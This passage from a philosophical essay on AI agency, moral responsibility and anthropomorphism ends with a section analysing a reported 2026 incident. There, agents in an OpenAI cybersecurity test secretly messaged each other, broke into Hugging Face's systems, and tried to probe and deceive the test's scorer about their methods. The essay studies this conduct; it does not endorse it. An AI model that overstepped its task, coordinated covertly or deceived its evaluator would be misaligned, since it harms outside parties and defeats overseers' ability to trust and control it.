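A sleepwalker who breaks a vase doesn't meet all three conditions, but someone who plans to break it normally does. When we explain a choice, we already assume that there were options, just as economists do when they explain what shoppers buy. To explain why a chess program retreated its bishop, for example, we compare the retreat with castling and with taking the knight. A deterministic chess program may therefore meet the second condition, even though its code and the position fix its next move. Some philosophers will object that the rules allow the other moves but the program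 couldn't really have made them.

Even if the chess program meets all three conditions, they don't seem to be enough for responsibility. A two-year-old may bite her brother intentionally when she could have walked away. Her parents don't blame her as they would an adult, because she doesn't yet understand why biting is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. A system could have goals, options and control over its actions without being able to respond to moral reasons.

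Moral concern has a different basis from responsibility. A newborn isn't responsible for anything, yet it is wrong to hurt her. Courts can hold a company responsible for breaking a contract, but the company has no feelings of its own. Freire and colleagues describe research that separates perceived agency, such as planning and self-control, from perceived experience, such as pain and pleasure.

If frustrating a system's desires can harm it, then whether it has desires matters to whether it deserves moral concern, although *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that moral concern may require consciousness too. People who want to base moral concern on desires have to say which desires count, because if every state we could usefully call a desire did, opening a window on a cold day would harm a thermostat.

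### Whether to avoid the words

A convenient description can easily lead to these stronger conclusions, so some writers think it is safest to avoid the description. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), McDermott complained about program parts with names such as "understand", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling a program's main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding. He also made fun of the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program, because its name had caused so much unnecessary excitement.

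McDermott's test also works for trained networks. A researcher who finds a pattern of activity and labels it "deception" could call it "pattern 4071" instead. The researcher would then have to show what activates the pattern and what the model does differently without it. If the evidence sounds convincing only under the original label, it is too weak to justify that label.

Freire and colleagues give a similar warning to everyone who talks about AI systems. They review twenty-one concerns about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that aren't human. In one well-known experiment, people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and described a chase, a fight and an escape. People see goals so easily that seeing them in a machine is weak evidence that it has any. Grammar may add to the effect, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is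 the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

One proposal is to describe each of a system's capacities separately and to call the system an "agentic tool". An agentic tool can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, but its objectives and limits come from the people who design and use it. The term doesn't imply that the system has human-like motives or moral responsibility.

Freire and colleagues also conclude that there is no strong evidence that current systems have the forms of agency that people sometimes attribute to them. This seems right about moral agency but much less clear about planning. Their own advice to consider each capacity separately is a reason not to give one verdict on all of them.

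Refusing to use mental words can also discard information. *Can AI systems have free will?* observes that no software engineer could work without describing a computer as running applications, although a description of its circuits would also be correct. Similarly, people may need to mention a system's goals to explain why it did one thing rather than another. Even Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are autonomous agents, warn against dismissing them as simple statistical machines. People who dismiss them this way may conclude that the main danger is others believing the hype, and overlook what the models can do.

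McDermott's objection is compatible with this. He wanted researchers to justify using a mental word by showing what the program did, and some programs could meet that standard. Researchers can say that a system "wanted" something as long as they can also say what it would have done differently if it hadn't.

### Why agents joined an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI language-model agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to obtain a secret string, the flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

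Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

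The main rival explanation is that the agents wanted answers, which they might have found in stored solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
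| Solutions or transcripts | 89 |
| Access or resources that the group could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have given both of the most common reasons, so the counts can't show which one mattered more. The AI systems therefore also picked a primary motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

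The agents' situation supports this ranking. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. The agents had also found a shortcut to the flag. They didn't simply submit the flag, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. An agent in this position has little use for another copy of the answer, but it has a strong reason to find out how the scorer decides.

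This belief was false, because OpenAI wasn't checking the agents' methods. They could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag. It is therefore hard to explain why they spent days trying to deceive the scorer about their methods without mentioning beliefs. Their false belief does explain it, and implies that many of them would have behaved differently if they had known the truth.

The investigators didn't have time to check the classification carefully, and they say the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might have wanted other agents' transcripts because they could reveal how the scorer worked. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

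Written reasoning can also justify an action without having caused it. In this case, though, the agents showed strong interest in altering the record of their actions but none in altering their reasoning, which suggests that they weren't writing the reasoning to mislead the scorer.

A better test would be to tell some agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. This resembles the test for intended effects, because it removes the need to deceive the scorer and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. It would support the investigators' conclusion if the agents then submitted the flag and ignored Hugging Face, and count against that conclusion if they kept looking for solutions. METR couldn't run such a test on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model.

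Even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't imply that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, or that these models want information about scorers when doing other work. It also leaves open what the agents ultimately wanted. Learning about the scorer was a way to get a passing score, but some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only other agents. These agents seem to have had some goal besides their own scores. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain this, but the investigators didn't examine that possibility.

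The motive also leaves open whether the agents were responsible. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This is some evidence that an agent can reflect on its reasons and revise them. Dung considers that ability, together with beliefs, enough for acting for reasons. The exchange is weaker evidence of moral understanding, since an agent can follow a rule against social engineering without understanding why deceiving people is wrong.

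OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The term "agentic tool" is therefore slightly misleading if it suggests that these systems' objectives stay within what people specified. But people are still responsible when a system pursues a goal that nobody assigned. OpenAI trained the models, ran them with reduced safeguards and unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks.

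The motive also isn't evidence that anything mattered to the agents in a way that deserves moral concern. One agent wrote that it was doing an "emotional check" before deciding whether to risk its own task for the group. A language model without feelings can learn that phrase from people who have them, so we would need separate evidence that the agent felt anything.
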